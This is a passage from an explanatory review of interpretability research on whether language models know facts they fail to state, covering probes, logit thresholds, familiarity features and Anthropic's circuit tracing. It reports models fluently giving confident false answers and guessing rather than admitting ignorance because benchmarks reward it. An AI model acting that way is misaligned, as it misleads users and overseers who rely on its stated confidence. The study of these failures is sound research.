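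Sok and colleagues also found that reasoning can fix most of the errors that the cue fixes. For Llama 3.1 8B, at least one of 16 reasoned attempts was right for 77% of these errors, compared with 59% of all errors. They treat success by reasoning as a sign that the model has encoded the fact, and credit this criterion to Calderon and colleagues. But Calderon and colleagues deliberately exclude thinking from their test for encoding, because a model could reason or guess its way to the answer. One success in 16 is also a lenient standard, especially since prompting the Gemma models to reason seemed mainly to make their answers more varied. The overlap shows that the model can produce these answers, which is weaker than showing that it holds them.

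### Right answers that come second

A simpler approach is to look at answers that had a high probability but that the model didn't give. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, give the example of a model that names Seattle as the capital of Washington state but also assigns a high probability to Olympia, the right answer. Their measure, Hits@k, is the share of questions for which the right answer is among the model's k most probable tokens.

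On questions about the most popular subjects in DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia, Llama 3 8B had an accuracy of only 9.8%, but its Hits@5 was 48% and its Hits@100 was 90.5%. (The main text gives 57.9% for Hits@5 on DBpedia, which is higher than any Hits@5 figure in the detailed results for this model.)

But Tao and colleagues count a token as a match if it shares three consecutive characters with the right answer. If the answer is "Wellington", the token "ton" would count. Among 100 tokens, some are bound to match by chance. A token can also rank highly because it belongs to a plausible answer. A model that knows only that Olympia is a city in Washington state might reasonably rank it just below Seattle as the state's capital.

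A second experiment gives a more realistic idea of how much can be recovered. The prompt told models to say "unsure" if they didn't know, and they often did. The researchers then blocked "unsure" and other empty responses and had the model answer again, starting from the most probable remaining token. Accuracy for Llama 3 8B on those popular subjects rose from 9.8% to 13.6%. On DBpedia, Llama 3 70B gained the most, from 11.2% to 23.0%, while Mistral 7B barely improved, from 16.5% to 16.7%.

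So a model does sometimes abstain when it could have answered correctly, but far less often than Hits@100 suggests. When this method turns an "unsure" into an answer, that answer may also be wrong, and the gain in accuracy doesn't measure how many new errors came with it. Gekhman and colleagues' Volvo example was more extreme, because the right answer ranked first by one internal measure and the model still never said it.

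### Confident errors

A model can also fail in the opposite way, by fluently giving an answer it doesn't hold. Some wrong answers are recall failures instead, so *HACK* (2025) sorts errors both by whether the model has the necessary knowledge and by how certain it is of its answer.

Language models can make errors with high certainty even when they have the correct knowledge. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) found this across models and datasets in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, using separate methods to detect knowledge and to measure uncertainty.

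This is a problem for any system that catches errors by looking for low certainty. If it sends answers below 60% certainty to a human, a wrong answer at 95% gets no human review. The 95% figure is also not enough to determine whether the model lacks the fact or failed to recall it.

These errors fit both halves of the problem, since the model confidently says something false while holding something true. To study fluent answers that the model has no knowledge to support, researchers need questions about things it can't know, and the easiest way to get them is to ask about something made up.

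### A model that had only read Classical Chinese

Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, trained a small model from scratch on 1.56 billion tokens of Classical Chinese, the literary language Chinese writers used until the early twentieth century. They gave it no post-training, so nobody had rewarded it for admitting ignorance or sounding confident.

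They then showed it three kinds of historical statement, with 92 of each:

- **Real:** the general Huo Qubing marches out from Longxi.
- **Invented:** Emperor Taizong orders the general Li Jing to conquer the Arab Empire.
- **Half-invented:** the poet Su Shi passes the imperial examination, which he really did, and presents the art of flying.

The researchers measured the model's surprise with *perplexity*. A perplexity of 31 means that, on average, the model was as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among 31 equally likely ones. Perplexity averaged 31 for the real events, 75 for the invented ones and 133 for the half-invented ones.

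None of this surprise turned into doubt in what the model wrote. The researchers counted phrases such as "not known" and "never heard of" in its answers. These appeared in 8.3% of answers to familiar kinds of question and only 3.5% of answers to unfamiliar ones. The reason seems to be that officials in the old texts often say "this foolish minister does not know" out of politeness and then give a detailed answer. The model had learned the manners. (The difference between the two rates comes from seven snapshots of one training run, so Chen and colleagues treat it as suggestive only.)

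When prompted with a sentence about the explorer Zhang Qian returning from India with the art of flight, the model wrote that the emperor was greatly pleased.

Between the first and last training snapshots, the ratio of the model's surprise at invented events to its surprise at real ones rose from 1.21 to 1.50, while the rate at which it expressed doubt on unfamiliar questions varied between about 2% and 8% with no upward trend. This is weak evidence that the model got better at distinguishing real events from invented ones without expressing more doubt, because the surprise figures come from only three statements of each kind. With so few statements, even the final difference between real and invented events could easily be chance (p = 0.27). The difference across 92 statements is far more secure, but it was measured at only one point in training, so it doesn't show growth.

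Surprise may also reflect familiar wording more than knowledge of history. The phrase about Huo Qubing marching out from Longxi appears 40 times in the training text, while the phrase for conquering the Arab Empire never appears. The second statement could therefore surprise a model that has no information about whether the event happened.

Perplexity is also calculated from token probabilities, the usual measure of verbal fluency, so the experiment doesn't separate knowing from fluency. It does separate fluency from expressions of doubt, because invented statements had higher perplexity but the model's output didn't express uncertainty about them.

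Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in other models without post-training. Four English models and the largest of three Japanese ones assigned lower probability to invented history than to real history, while the two smaller Japanese models did not. None of the seven expressed significantly more doubt on unfamiliar questions, though those questions were separate from the history statements. When asked to complete a sentence about the population of Mars, the largest English model answered 6.6 billion.

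All of these models are tiny by current standards, with at most 1.56 billion parameters. They show that small models can learn to predict text without learning to admit ignorance, but not whether much larger models would do the same.

### Why guessing pays

Most chatbots have been post-trained and can say "I don't know", but they often guess anyway. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare them to students in a hard exam. They argue that some errors arise in the first stage of training, because a model that can't tell a false statement from a true one will sometimes produce the false one. The errors then persist because most tests reward guessing.

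The arithmetic is simple. Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that has a 20% chance of being right expects 0.2 points if it guesses and nothing if it abstains, so it should always guess. Now suppose that a wrong answer costs c points. Guessing with a probability p of being right is worth

p − c(1 − p)

which is above zero only if p is greater than c/(1 + c). With a penalty of 1 point, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% sure. With a penalty of 3 points, it should be more than 75% sure.

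Kalai and colleagues want the main existing tests to change their scoring, since adding a few specialised tests of made-up answers wouldn't change what the popular ones reward. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that, among the benchmarks it discusses, only WildBench, which scores replies to real user requests out of 10, gives partial credit for uncertainty. Even on WildBench, judging by its scoring guide, "I don't know" would probably get a lower mark than a fair answer with small invented details.

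A model might therefore guess confidently even with an excellent internal signal that it lacks the answer, because training rewarded guessing. Similarly, a student who fills in every box on a multiple-choice exam may know which answers are guesses. Incentives can't fully explain this, though, because the Classical Chinese model didn't indicate when it lacked an answer either, and nobody had trained it to do well on tests.

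One way to measure a model's tendency to guess is to take the questions it fails to answer correctly and count how often it gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. If a model gets 60 questions right and 30 wrong and abstains on 10, its guessing rate is 30/40, or 75%, while its overall error rate is 30%. A model that gets 95 right and 5 wrong has a guessing rate of 100%, although it makes far fewer mistakes. The rate describes a model's willingness to answer, and doesn't distinguish a fact the model holds but can't recall from one it never learned.

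### Do the two failures add up to a double dissociation?

At first sight, knowing an answer can be separated from saying it. Models sometimes fail to give an answer they know, as with the reverse questions, and sometimes state one without knowing it, as with the population of Mars.

"Saying" means producing the right answer in the first group of cases, but producing any answer in the second. A model that says "Seattle" when it could have said "Olympia" is still fluent, because it has produced a well-formed sentence with the wrong city in it. In both groups, then, fluency is intact and the right answer is missing. A double dissociation would also need cases where fluency breaks down and knowledge survives. The closest case here is the model that says "unsure" with the right answer in second place, but "unsure" is a fluent reply too.

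A single process can also produce both failures. Imagine a model that gives every possible answer one score and says whichever scores highest. The numbers here are invented:

| | Held fact, direct question | Held fact, reverse question | Fact not held |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Score of the right answer** | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| **Score of the best wrong option in multiple choice** | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Score of the best wrong answer overall** | 4 | 4 | 4 |
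| **Result in free answering** | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| **Result in multiple choice** | Right | Right | Wrong |

The middle column reproduces the reversal curse. Asking the question backwards lowers the right answer's score below that of the best wrong answer overall, but not below those of the wrong options in multiple choice. A first-token cue could bring back the right answer by excluding the best wrong one, and thinking could do so by raising the right answer's score. In the last column, the model gives a wrong answer with the same score as in the middle column, so it would sound just as sure. This model has no separate mechanism for knowing.

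Real models may well be more complicated than this. The right fact might never reach the point where the model selects its answer, or it might get there but be outweighed by a competing answer. A familiar name might also trigger an answer when the model has no fact to retrieve. All three look like the same wrong answer in the output, and we could tell them apart only by examining the model's internal states.

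## Reading unsaid answers from a model's internal states

With an open model, researchers can train a probe on the model's internal states to check whether those states contain a right answer that the model didn't give.

By early 2025, several groups had tried to read unsaid answers from a model's internal states. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2023) found a direction for truth without labelled examples. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) describes a classifier trained to tell true statements from false ones. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2025) found that a model sometimes encodes the right answer while writing a wrong one. Gekhman and colleagues argue that this work only hinted at hidden knowledge, because nobody had defined it or said what would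 demonstrate it.

### Knowledge as ranking

Gekhman and colleagues define knowing a fact as ranking right answers above wrong ones. Take a question q, a set of candidate answers, and a scoring method S that gives each candidate a number. Pair every right answer a with every plausible wrong answer b. Then

K(q; S) = (pairs with S(q, a) > S(q, b)) / (all pairs)

A K of 1 means that every right answer scores higher than every wrong one, and random scores give a K of about 0.5. The full definition also averages over different wordings of the question, but the experiment used one wording to save computation.

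On the Volvo B58 question, token probability ranked three of the eight pairs correctly, and the probe ranked all eight correctly. P(True), the score from asking the model whether a candidate is correct, ranked five correctly, or 0.625. It ranked "Volvo Buses" (0.980) above three wrong answers and level with "BMW Group", and a tie counts as a failure. It ranked "Volvo" (0.926) above two wrong answers.

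A higher K doesn't always mean a better final answer. Suppose one model ranks five candidates as right, wrong, wrong, wrong, right, and another ranks them as wrong, right, right, wrong, wrong. Two right and three wrong answers make six right-wrong pairs. The first model orders three of these pairs correctly and the second orders four, so the second has the higher K, but only the first ranks a right answer at the top. (The paper mistakenly divides by ten here instead of six.)

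An *external* score uses only the probabilities the model gives to its output tokens, while an *internal* score can use anything the model computes along the way. A model has *hidden knowledge* of a set of facts if some internal score gives a higher average K than every external score, by a statistically significant margin.

### A thousand answers to each question

The experiment covered about 1,700 questions on four kinds of fact: who married a given person, who made a product, which record label represents a musician and who wrote a book. The researchers chose these because they are hard to guess and have a single answer.

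They ran Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B as follows:

1. The model answered each question 1,000 times by sampling and once by greedy decoding.
2. Another model, Qwen2.5 14B, compared every answer with the reference answer. The researchers checked 1,080 of its verdicts by hand and estimated that it was over 99% accurate. (Wrong answers outnumbered right ones by about 60 to 1, which makes that figure easier to reach. For manufacturers, about 9% of the answers it accepted were wrong.)
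3. If the reference answer had not come up, which happened on 64% of questions, the researchers added it to the candidates.
4. They scored every candidate with the probe and with three external scores: the answer's token probability, the same probability adjusted for length, and P(True).

They trained the probe on 2,000 other questions, each paired with a right answer the model had given by greedy decoding and a wrong answer it had also produced. They chose questions the model could answer so that the probe would learn to tell right answers from wrong ones. A probe trained on a mix of questions the model could and couldn't answer might only learn to spot topics the model knows.

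The probe had the highest average K in all 12 combinations of model and type of fact. Its average gap over the best external score was 40%, with 57% for Gemma, 48% for Mistral and 14% for Llama. These gaps are relative, so if the best external score ranked half the pairs correctly, a 40% gap would mean the probe ranked 70% correctly. In a smaller run with 200 samples per question, the gap for Qwen3 32B was 12.5%.

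P(True) was always the best of the external scores, which don't use the model's internal states. Models were therefore better at judging an answer they were shown than at giving it a high probability themselves.

On 56% of questions, all 1,000 answers sampled from the model were wrong. In about one in six of these cases, or 9% of all questions, the probe still ranked the reference answer above every wrong candidate. The 9% falls to 7.2% if the model must also have given the reference answer a probability below 1%.

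Luck can't explain much of this. Qwen2.5 rejected about 311,000 answers to the marriage questions, or more than 200 per question for each model, so a random ranking would seldom have put the right spouse first. The reference answer might also have stood out because it was the only candidate the model hadn't written. But the right answers in the probe's training data were ones the model gave readily, so the probe should, if anything, have given a low score to an answer the model almost never gives.

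The researchers also tried using the probe to choose among the 1,000 answers. These are the percentages of questions answered correctly:

| Method | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Greedy decoding** | 22.1 | 18.8 | 22.7 |
| **Highest token probability** | 23.6 | 20.0 | 23.2 |
| **Highest probe score** | 25.4 | 22.0 | 23.7 |
| **Highest probe score, reference answer added** | 34.5 | 33.9 | 27.6 |
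| **Perfect choice among the samples** | 44.2 | 38.9 | 49.8 |

Gemma had the largest gap in K, yet the probe improved its answers by only one percentage point. Most of what the probe got right in Gemma was the order of candidates further down the list. The fourth row shows how much more the probe could do if the right answer were always available, but nobody can use that method in practice because the researchers had to supply the answer.

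### A verdict lost at one threshold

Villuri and colleagues accept that a model's internal states can contain information missing from its answers, but they dispute how much of that information can be found only by examining those states. A model that answers YES to every question may still give YES a higher output score when YES is right than when it is wrong.

Suppose a model judges six conclusions, three valid and three invalid, and always answers YES when the logit margin between YES and NO is above zero. These margins are invented:

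| | Margins | Answers with threshold 0 | Answers with threshold 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Valid** | 6.0, 5.1, 4.2 | YES, YES, YES | YES, YES, YES |
| **Invalid** | 4.6, 3.5, 3.0 | YES, YES, YES | YES, NO, NO |

With a threshold of 0, the model gets three out of six right, which is no better than chance. But in eight of the nine pairs of one valid and one invalid conclusion, the valid one has the higher margin, for an AUROC of 0.89. Moving the threshold to 4 raises accuracy to five out of six without changing anything inside the model.

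The real numbers for Qwen3-0.6B are close to these. The test had 1,200 items, made from 30 patterns of logical proof, each written in 20 subject areas. Half the conclusions followed from their premises. The other half differed from a valid conclusion by one change of meaning, such as swapping which of two pieces of software had been built and which had been tested. The model answered YES to all 1,200 items. A probe trained on 29 of the proof patterns and tested on the remaining one reached an AUROC of 0.964, and the margin reached 0.887 without any training.

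The average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero. Subtracting one fixed number from every margin raised accuracy from 50% to 81%, with the number again fitted on 29 patterns and tested on the remaining one. Setting the threshold at the median margin worked equally well and required knowing only that half the items were valid.

Putting four worked examples in the prompt gave almost the same accuracy, 81.4%. The examples brought the average margin to within 0.01 standard deviations of zero and mostly preserved the order of the items. Letting the model reason at length raised accuracy to 90.2%, higher than any threshold on the original margins could have achieved.

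Villuri and colleagues then varied the wording, the answer words and the order of the options in five models. Across 90 versions of the prompt, accuracy fell steadily as the average margin moved away from zero (rank correlation −0.93), while the ranking of items changed much less. A test that counts only YES and NO answers can therefore underestimate what a model knows because of how the prompt is worded.

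Larger Qwen3 models had less to repair:

| | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Accuracy of written answers** | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| **AUROC of the margin** | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| **AUROC of the probe** | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| **Accuracy after correcting the threshold** | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |

The 8B model wrote worse answers than the 4B model because 113 of its 1,200 replies used neither YES nor NO. Its margins were fine, so it had failed to state the answer in the required form.

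### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

When a model's answers carry no information, comparing the margin with a probe can distinguish three explanations:

| | Margin | Probe | What could recover the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Miscalibrated** | Ranks well | Ranks well | A better threshold |
| **Concealed** | Near chance | Ranks well | Access to internal states |
| **Absent** | Near chance | Near chance | Nothing the probe can find |

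A model can fit more than one row of the table. On the logic test, Qwen3-0.6B was mostly miscalibrated, but its margin had also lost some information, which gave the probe a lead of 0.076. That lead shrank to 0.010 in the 4B model and 0.008 in the 8B model, but the probe still gave the right verdict on 63% of the 82 items that the 4B model got wrong.

"Absent" means only that a linear probe found no more than the output already showed, and a more powerful probe might find something. Villuri and colleagues needed to show that their probe would find nothing when there was nothing to find, so they built a test with no clues in the wording. An ant starts at the centre of a grid and makes a series of moves, such as three units left and two up. The task is to determine whether a given position is where the ant ends up. The false positions are the true endpoints of other ants' paths, so identifying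 them requires following the moves. A probe given only the positions scored 0.500.

On paths of four to six moves, the 0.6B model's margin scored 0.538 and the probe 0.581. The model couldn't follow these paths, and there was very little for the probe to recover. On paths of two or three moves, the margin scored 0.587 and the probe 0.704.

The results on short paths fit less well with the paper's conclusion that most hidden knowledge is already in the output. The probe scored 0.204 above chance and the margin only 0.087, so the margin captured less than half of the probe's advantage over guessing, and the threshold explains less here than on the logic test. The model was also bad at this task, and half-finished computations may leave traces in its internal states that never reach the output.

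A model's output can also be wrong because the model swaps the answer labels. When the researchers replaced YES and NO with arbitrary letters, "B" for a valid conclusion and "A" for an invalid one, some larger models reversed them. With one order of the options, the 4B model's margin had an AUROC of 0.03, which becomes an almost perfect 0.97 if the margin's sign is flipped. The model could tell valid conclusions from invalid ones but attached the wrong letters to them, so moving the threshold can't fix the error.

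### Can the threshold explain the factual gap?

Subtracting a fixed number from every candidate answer's score can't change K, because K has no threshold. Gekhman and colleagues compared answers to the same question, and the subtraction leaves their order unchanged.

P(True) is in fact almost the same measure as Villuri and colleagues' margin. Despite the name, the prompt labelled the options "A" for correct and "B" for incorrect, and the score was the probability of "A" when those were the only two choices. If m is the logit margin between "A" and "B", then

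P(True) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

which rises whenever m rises. Two candidates with margins of 5 and 4 get 0.993 and 0.982. The model would call both correct, but P(True) still ranks them in the right order if the better answer has the 5. The 40% gap is therefore what remains after the threshold problem has gone, like the difference between 0.964 and 0.887 on the logic test.

Other parts of the challenge do apply to the factual result, including the one about the letters. P(True) was the best external score, so the models can't have reversed "A" and "B" in general, but a weaker confusion between the letters could have lowered that score. Using words instead of letters, or swapping the letters, would have tested this.

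The comparison also favored the probe, which learned from 2,000 questions with marked answers, while the external scores had no training. Under the definition, an internal score must beat *every* external one, but the comparison included only three. A classifier trained on a combination of output probabilities would have been harder to beat.

*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) comes closer to that comparison. It added internal states to a baseline that combined several kinds of information from the output, and measured the improvement in error detection. On multiple-choice questions, AUROC rose by 0.029 for a Qwen model and 0.060 for a Llama model. On a task about whether identifiers exist in a database, it rose by only 0.002 and 0.004, but the baseline was already near the maximum there. These gains are far smaller than a 40% gap might suggest, but the figures aren't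 directly comparable, because the AUROC gains concern answers to many different questions and the 40% gap concerns candidate answers to a single question.

### What the answer text gives away

Villuri and colleagues' other objection concerns free answers. They asked models to write a conclusion themselves, had two larger models judge whether it was right, and trained probes to predict the verdict. They also trained a classifier on ten visible features of the answer, including its length and whether it looked complete. For the 4B model, the visible features had an AUROC of 0.947 and the probe 0.818. (With a more lenient marking scheme these were 0.970 and 0.837.)

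The models mostly failed by writing fragments, so anyone could see which answers were bad. Keyword matching was also a poor way to mark the answers. It counted 15.7% as right, compared with 5.5% under the strict scheme, and it made probes appear to predict correctness when they were partly predicting which words the answer contained.

This is a serious problem for claims about long written answers, but a smaller one for Gekhman and colleagues, whose candidate answers were short names. Classifiers they trained on only the text of the question and answer scored between 49% and 51% on a test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so the right names evidently didn't look different from the wrong ones. A probe on the model's internal states scored 64%.

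But 64% is not a high score either. The probe's relative lead is large partly because the external scores performed so badly, so the internal signal could still be fairly weak.

Question difficulty can mislead in a similar way. A probe given answers to many questions can do well by recognising the hard ones, and so can a much simpler method that doesn't use the model's internal states. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a probe for correctness beat the best baseline built from features of the prompt by 2.4 percentage points, which was within the noise. On a set of obscure questions, it did 2.5 points worse. The paper suggests this is because correctness depends on the world and nothing forces the model to represent it, whereas the model has to represent its own decision to refuse.

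Comparing answers to the same question removes this advantage. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studied models that run their states through the same layers repeatedly. Once the baseline included question difficulty, internal states from early in the reasoning added little to comparisons across questions, but they could still distinguish between two answers to the same question. This supports Gekhman and colleagues' choice to calculate K separately for each question.

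### More believable falsehoods

The false statements in Azaria and Mitchell's early probe study included the claims that zebras fly and that hydrogen has an atomic number of 34. A language model assigns low probability to such sentences, so a probe could succeed by detecting low probability rather than falsehood.

Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, first repeated the original experiment and got nearly the same result, with 83% accuracy for Llama 2 7B at its best layer. They then built a harder set of statements. For each fact, they completed the sentence with each alternative in the data and measured the model's perplexity, which is lower for text the model rates as more likely. They kept the fact only if the true version was among the 10% with the lowest perplexity. They drew the false version from alternatives whose perplexity was at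 most 10% higher than the true version's.

The probe's accuracy fell only to 77%, even though the model now assigned true and false statements about the same probability on average, and often assigned the false ones a higher probability. This is fairly direct evidence that the probe was detecting something other than verbal fluency. Its accuracy was 93% for statements about cities but 63% for statements about animals.

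The researchers then tested probes on the model's own answers. They asked it each trivia question ten times and kept only the questions it got right about half the time, which gave them right and wrong answers to the same questions. Probes averaged between 55% and 60% accuracy on these answers across the layers tested, for both Llama 2 7B and OPT-6.7B. Adjusting the threshold made no real difference, so a badly set threshold doesn't explain the low accuracy.

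These results are discouraging for anyone who wants to catch a model's errors with a probe, but they conflict with Gekhman and colleagues' findings less than they seem to, because 64% is not far above 60%. A model's knowledge is also probably weakest on questions it gets right half the time, and both models were old and small. Together, the two studies suggest that internal states carry information about which answer is right, but that this information is weak on questions the model answers inconsistently.

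### Before the name arrives

All of these probes examine a statement or an answer that already exists. In the Volvo example, the model reads "Volvo Buses" and the probe classifies it as correct. That doesn't show that "Volvo Buses" was anywhere in the internal states while the model was generating "BMW". The model passes Gekhman and colleagues' test for knowing the answer, but the test measures recognition, like picking Jupiter from a list of planets.

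Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Before the Word*, tested whether a model's internal state reflects an answer before the answer appears in the text. The study gave three small models descriptions of 200 objects without their names, each followed by the words "This object is called". At that point, the model's internal state was closer to its state for the right name than to its states for most of ten comparable names. The names were ranked by closeness, and the right name scored 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. Its average score at the best layer was between 0.73 and 0.91, compared with 0.27 by chance.

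Other measurements were less encouraging. A method that inserts the state into a new prompt and has the model put it into words did little better than chance. Copying the states for the entire description into another prompt made the right name much more probable, but that amounts to giving the model the description again. When Cárdenas Piepereit copied only the last word's state from halfway through the layers, the right name was at most about 16% more probable than with a state from an unrelated description.

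The crucial cases are those in which a model failed to name an object but could pick its description from a list. The three models had 65, 33 and 39 such cases. The closeness measure made the right name about as easy to find in these cases as for similar objects that the model did name, but copying the description's states was less effective at bringing the name out. Some information about the name seems to remain when the model fails to produce it, though in a weaker form.

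A separate test for a fully formed answer that lacks only its word measured whether a model's states for a description and its paraphrase were as similar when naming failed as when it succeeded. The results were mixed. The states were as similar in Phi-3-mini. They appeared less similar in SmolLM2, but the difference didn't hold up under further checks, and Qwen2-0.5B had too few cases to tell.

### A gap that a word counter can open

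Probes can also read things other than facts. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) used them to read what a request requires of an AI system: whether it needs outside information, whether that information needs processing, and whether carrying out the request changes anything, as booking a flight does. Across four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, probes got all three right for 92.5% to 94.8% of 920 requests. When given an explanation of the categories and four examples, the models themselves classified 54% to 69% of the same requests correctly.

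Simple classifiers that saw only the text of the request, including one that just counted words and word pairs, scored 83% to 86%. Like the probes, they beat the models' own classifications. For Llama 3.1 8B, the probe beat the model's own classification by 26 points, and the best text classifier beat it by 18. Much of the gap therefore comes from learning the categories from 1,600 labelled requests instead of four, so the probes' lead doesn't show that the models knew what each request required and couldn't say it.

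The probes did better than the text classifiers on requests with misleading wording, such as a question about a report titled "Current Stock" that already states the number of cables. They got 58% to 62% right, compared with 36% to 39% for the classifiers. This is evidence that the probes pick up information beyond the surface wording, though their accuracy was well down from 94%.

### Decodable does not mean used

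Even a perfect probe would not show whether the model ever uses the information the probe extracts. A statistician might be able to predict patients' incomes from the addresses in a hospital's records, but that wouldn't mean the doctors take income into account.

Sometimes a probe may report information that the language model doesn't hold in that form. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) found that a simple linear probe, trained on a few dozen labelled examples, often estimated economic statistics from a language model's internal states better than the language model did in writing, especially for less common statistics. This held for models of up to 70 billion parameters, including one trained to reason at length. But if the states for a county reflect its population, industries and wealth, the probe could combine these into its own good estimate of unemployment, even if the language model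 had never stored an unemployment figure or worked one out.

The same doubt applies to the "Volvo Buses" example. Gekhman and colleagues made sure that their probe couldn't have learned the answers from its training questions, so the information that favoured "Volvo Buses" had to come from Gemma. But the probe may have combined that information in a way that Gemma never does when it answers. Their definition allows this, since it requires only that some internal score ranks the answers well. The definition also leaves open whether another model's states would work equally well. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) examines the related question of whether models have privileged knowledge of their own correctness.

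Villuri and colleagues, Choo and colleagues and Cárdenas Piepereit all acknowledge that reading information from a state doesn't show that the model uses it. Cárdenas Piepereit's patching goes further by showing that a copied state can make a name more probable, but only in a prompt built for the purpose. To find out what a model relies on when it answers an ordinary question, researchers have to change its state as it answers and see whether the answer changes.

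## Internal signals of knowing, and what happens when they are altered

Suppose a user asks a model which sport Michael Jordan plays. The answer the model holds is "basketball". The knowledge signal only marks Jordan as someone the model can answer questions about, so it would be just as strong for a famous chess player.

If a researcher replaces "basketball" with "chess" inside the model, the model should therefore name the wrong sport. If the researcher instead turns down the signal of knowing, the model should decline to answer, even though its weights still connect Jordan with basketball.

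### Features for known and unknown names

The familiarity signal that Ferrando and colleagues found in 2024 is the starting point for much of this work. Their sparse autoencoder rewrites an internal state x as a sum:

x ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed direction, called a *feature*, and each a is the strength of that feature in this state. Training penalises the autoencoder for using many features at once, so almost all of the a's are zero. The state for "LeBron James" might combine a feature for basketball with one for familiar people. Researchers work out what each feature means after training, by looking at the texts that activate it.

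To find features for familiarity, the researchers scored each feature as the share of known names that activated it minus the share of unknown names that did. A feature active on 90% of known names and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.85. They wanted features that worked for every kind of name, so they ranked each feature by its lowest score across players, films, cities and songs.

The researchers then steered the model by adding one feature's direction to its internal state, scaled to about twice the state's length, at the end of the name and at the tokens that close the user's message. In the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, adding the unknown-name feature made the model decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown subjects, as well as a question about a well-known basketball player. Removing that feature's direction from the model's weights made refusals much rarer.

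Adding the known-name feature had a smaller effect, but it could make the model invent an answer instead of refusing. For example, the unmodified model declined a question about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who doesn't exist, but made up an answer when the feature was added. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. By contrast, Brzezinka studied graded familiarity signals and found that steering could suppress abstention as easily as induce it.

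The autoencoder learned its features from the base model, yet those features controlled refusals in the chat model. Ferrando and colleagues take this as a sign that chat training linked refusal to a signal already present in the base model.

### Why Claude declines by default

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how features like these work together in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's chat models. For the question about Michael Jordan, the process runs roughly as follows:

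1. A question from a user activates "can't answer" features, whatever the question is about. Declining is the default.
2. The word "sport" activates other features that push the model towards naming a sport.
3. Jordan's name activates "known entity" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features.
4. Claude is now free to name a sport, and features specific to Jordan make it basketball.

If the question is about an unknown person, Michael Batkin, the third step fails and Claude declines to answer. When the researchers artificially switched on the "known answer" features, Claude said that Batkin plays chess. Claude was already primed to name a sport, but it had no facts about Batkin to guide the choice.

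The opposite intervention worked less well. Turning down the "known answer" features for Jordan only sometimes made Claude express uncertainty, and activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make it decline. The changes also had to be large compared with the features' usual activity, so the circuit is probably only part of the mechanism.

The same process can go wrong without any intervention when Claude recognises a name but doesn't know the fact the user wants. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude gave the title of a famous paper Karpathy didn't write. Some of the "known" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed them enough, Claude declined to answer. It also declined, with no features suppressed, when the question named a less famous researcher.

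The signal correctly marked Karpathy's name as familiar. But familiarity with a person doesn't reliably indicate whether the model can supply a particular fact about them, so a strong signal can allow a fluent wrong answer. The example also doesn't show whether Claude had no Karpathy paper in its weights or had one and failed to recall it.

### Recognising a name without knowing the facts

Small models show a wide gap between familiarity with a name and knowledge of facts about it. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, tested four Polish models with between 1.5 and 11 billion parameters on questions about 42 famous athletes, 42 obscure ones and 42 invented ones. The study measured familiarity by how concentrated the activity was across a model's neurons just before the answer began. In every model, this measure separated the famous names from the invented ones almost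 perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.94.

Accuracy was another matter. These are the numbers of famous athletes, out of 42, that each model described correctly:

| | 1.5B | 4.5B | 7B | 11B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| **Strict marking** | 0 | 2 | 10 | 19 |
| **Lenient marking** | 6 | 16 | 24 | 33 |

The strict scheme required five correct answers out of five and could fail an answer only because it hit the length limit, so the score of zero is too harsh. The small models often identified the person correctly and then added an invented achievement, such as a world championship for the footballer Robert Lewandowski. Across 2,520 answers about the three groups of athletes, the four models declined to answer twice and hedged once.

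The measure separated famous athletes from obscure real ones as well as it separated them from invented ones, so it worked not just because invented names look odd. It was much less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones about the famous athletes. A probe reached an AUROC of 0.93 on that task in the largest model, but results varied across models and marking schemes.

### The Commit-Abstain Circuit

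A familiar name is only one reason to answer. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied the decision itself, using questions that have no definite answer or that come with a text from which the answer is missing. Their measure compares two logits just before the model writes its first token:

Δ = (highest logit of any token that opens an answer) − (highest logit of any token that opens an abstention)

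The model favours answering if Δ is zero or more, and abstaining if it is negative. On one unanswerable question, Qwen 3.5 4B had a Δ of 3.25, which means its most likely answer opening was about 26 times as probable as its most likely abstention opening. In 97.6% of cases, the sign of Δ matched whether the models went on to answer or abstain.

Across ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and three benchmarks, Δ separated answerable from unanswerable questions with a mean AUROC of 0.81. But the models still favoured an answer on 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for Qwen 9B to 41% for Gemma 4B. Δ therefore ranked the questions fairly well, but the models' decisions were worse, much as in Villuri and colleagues' logic test.

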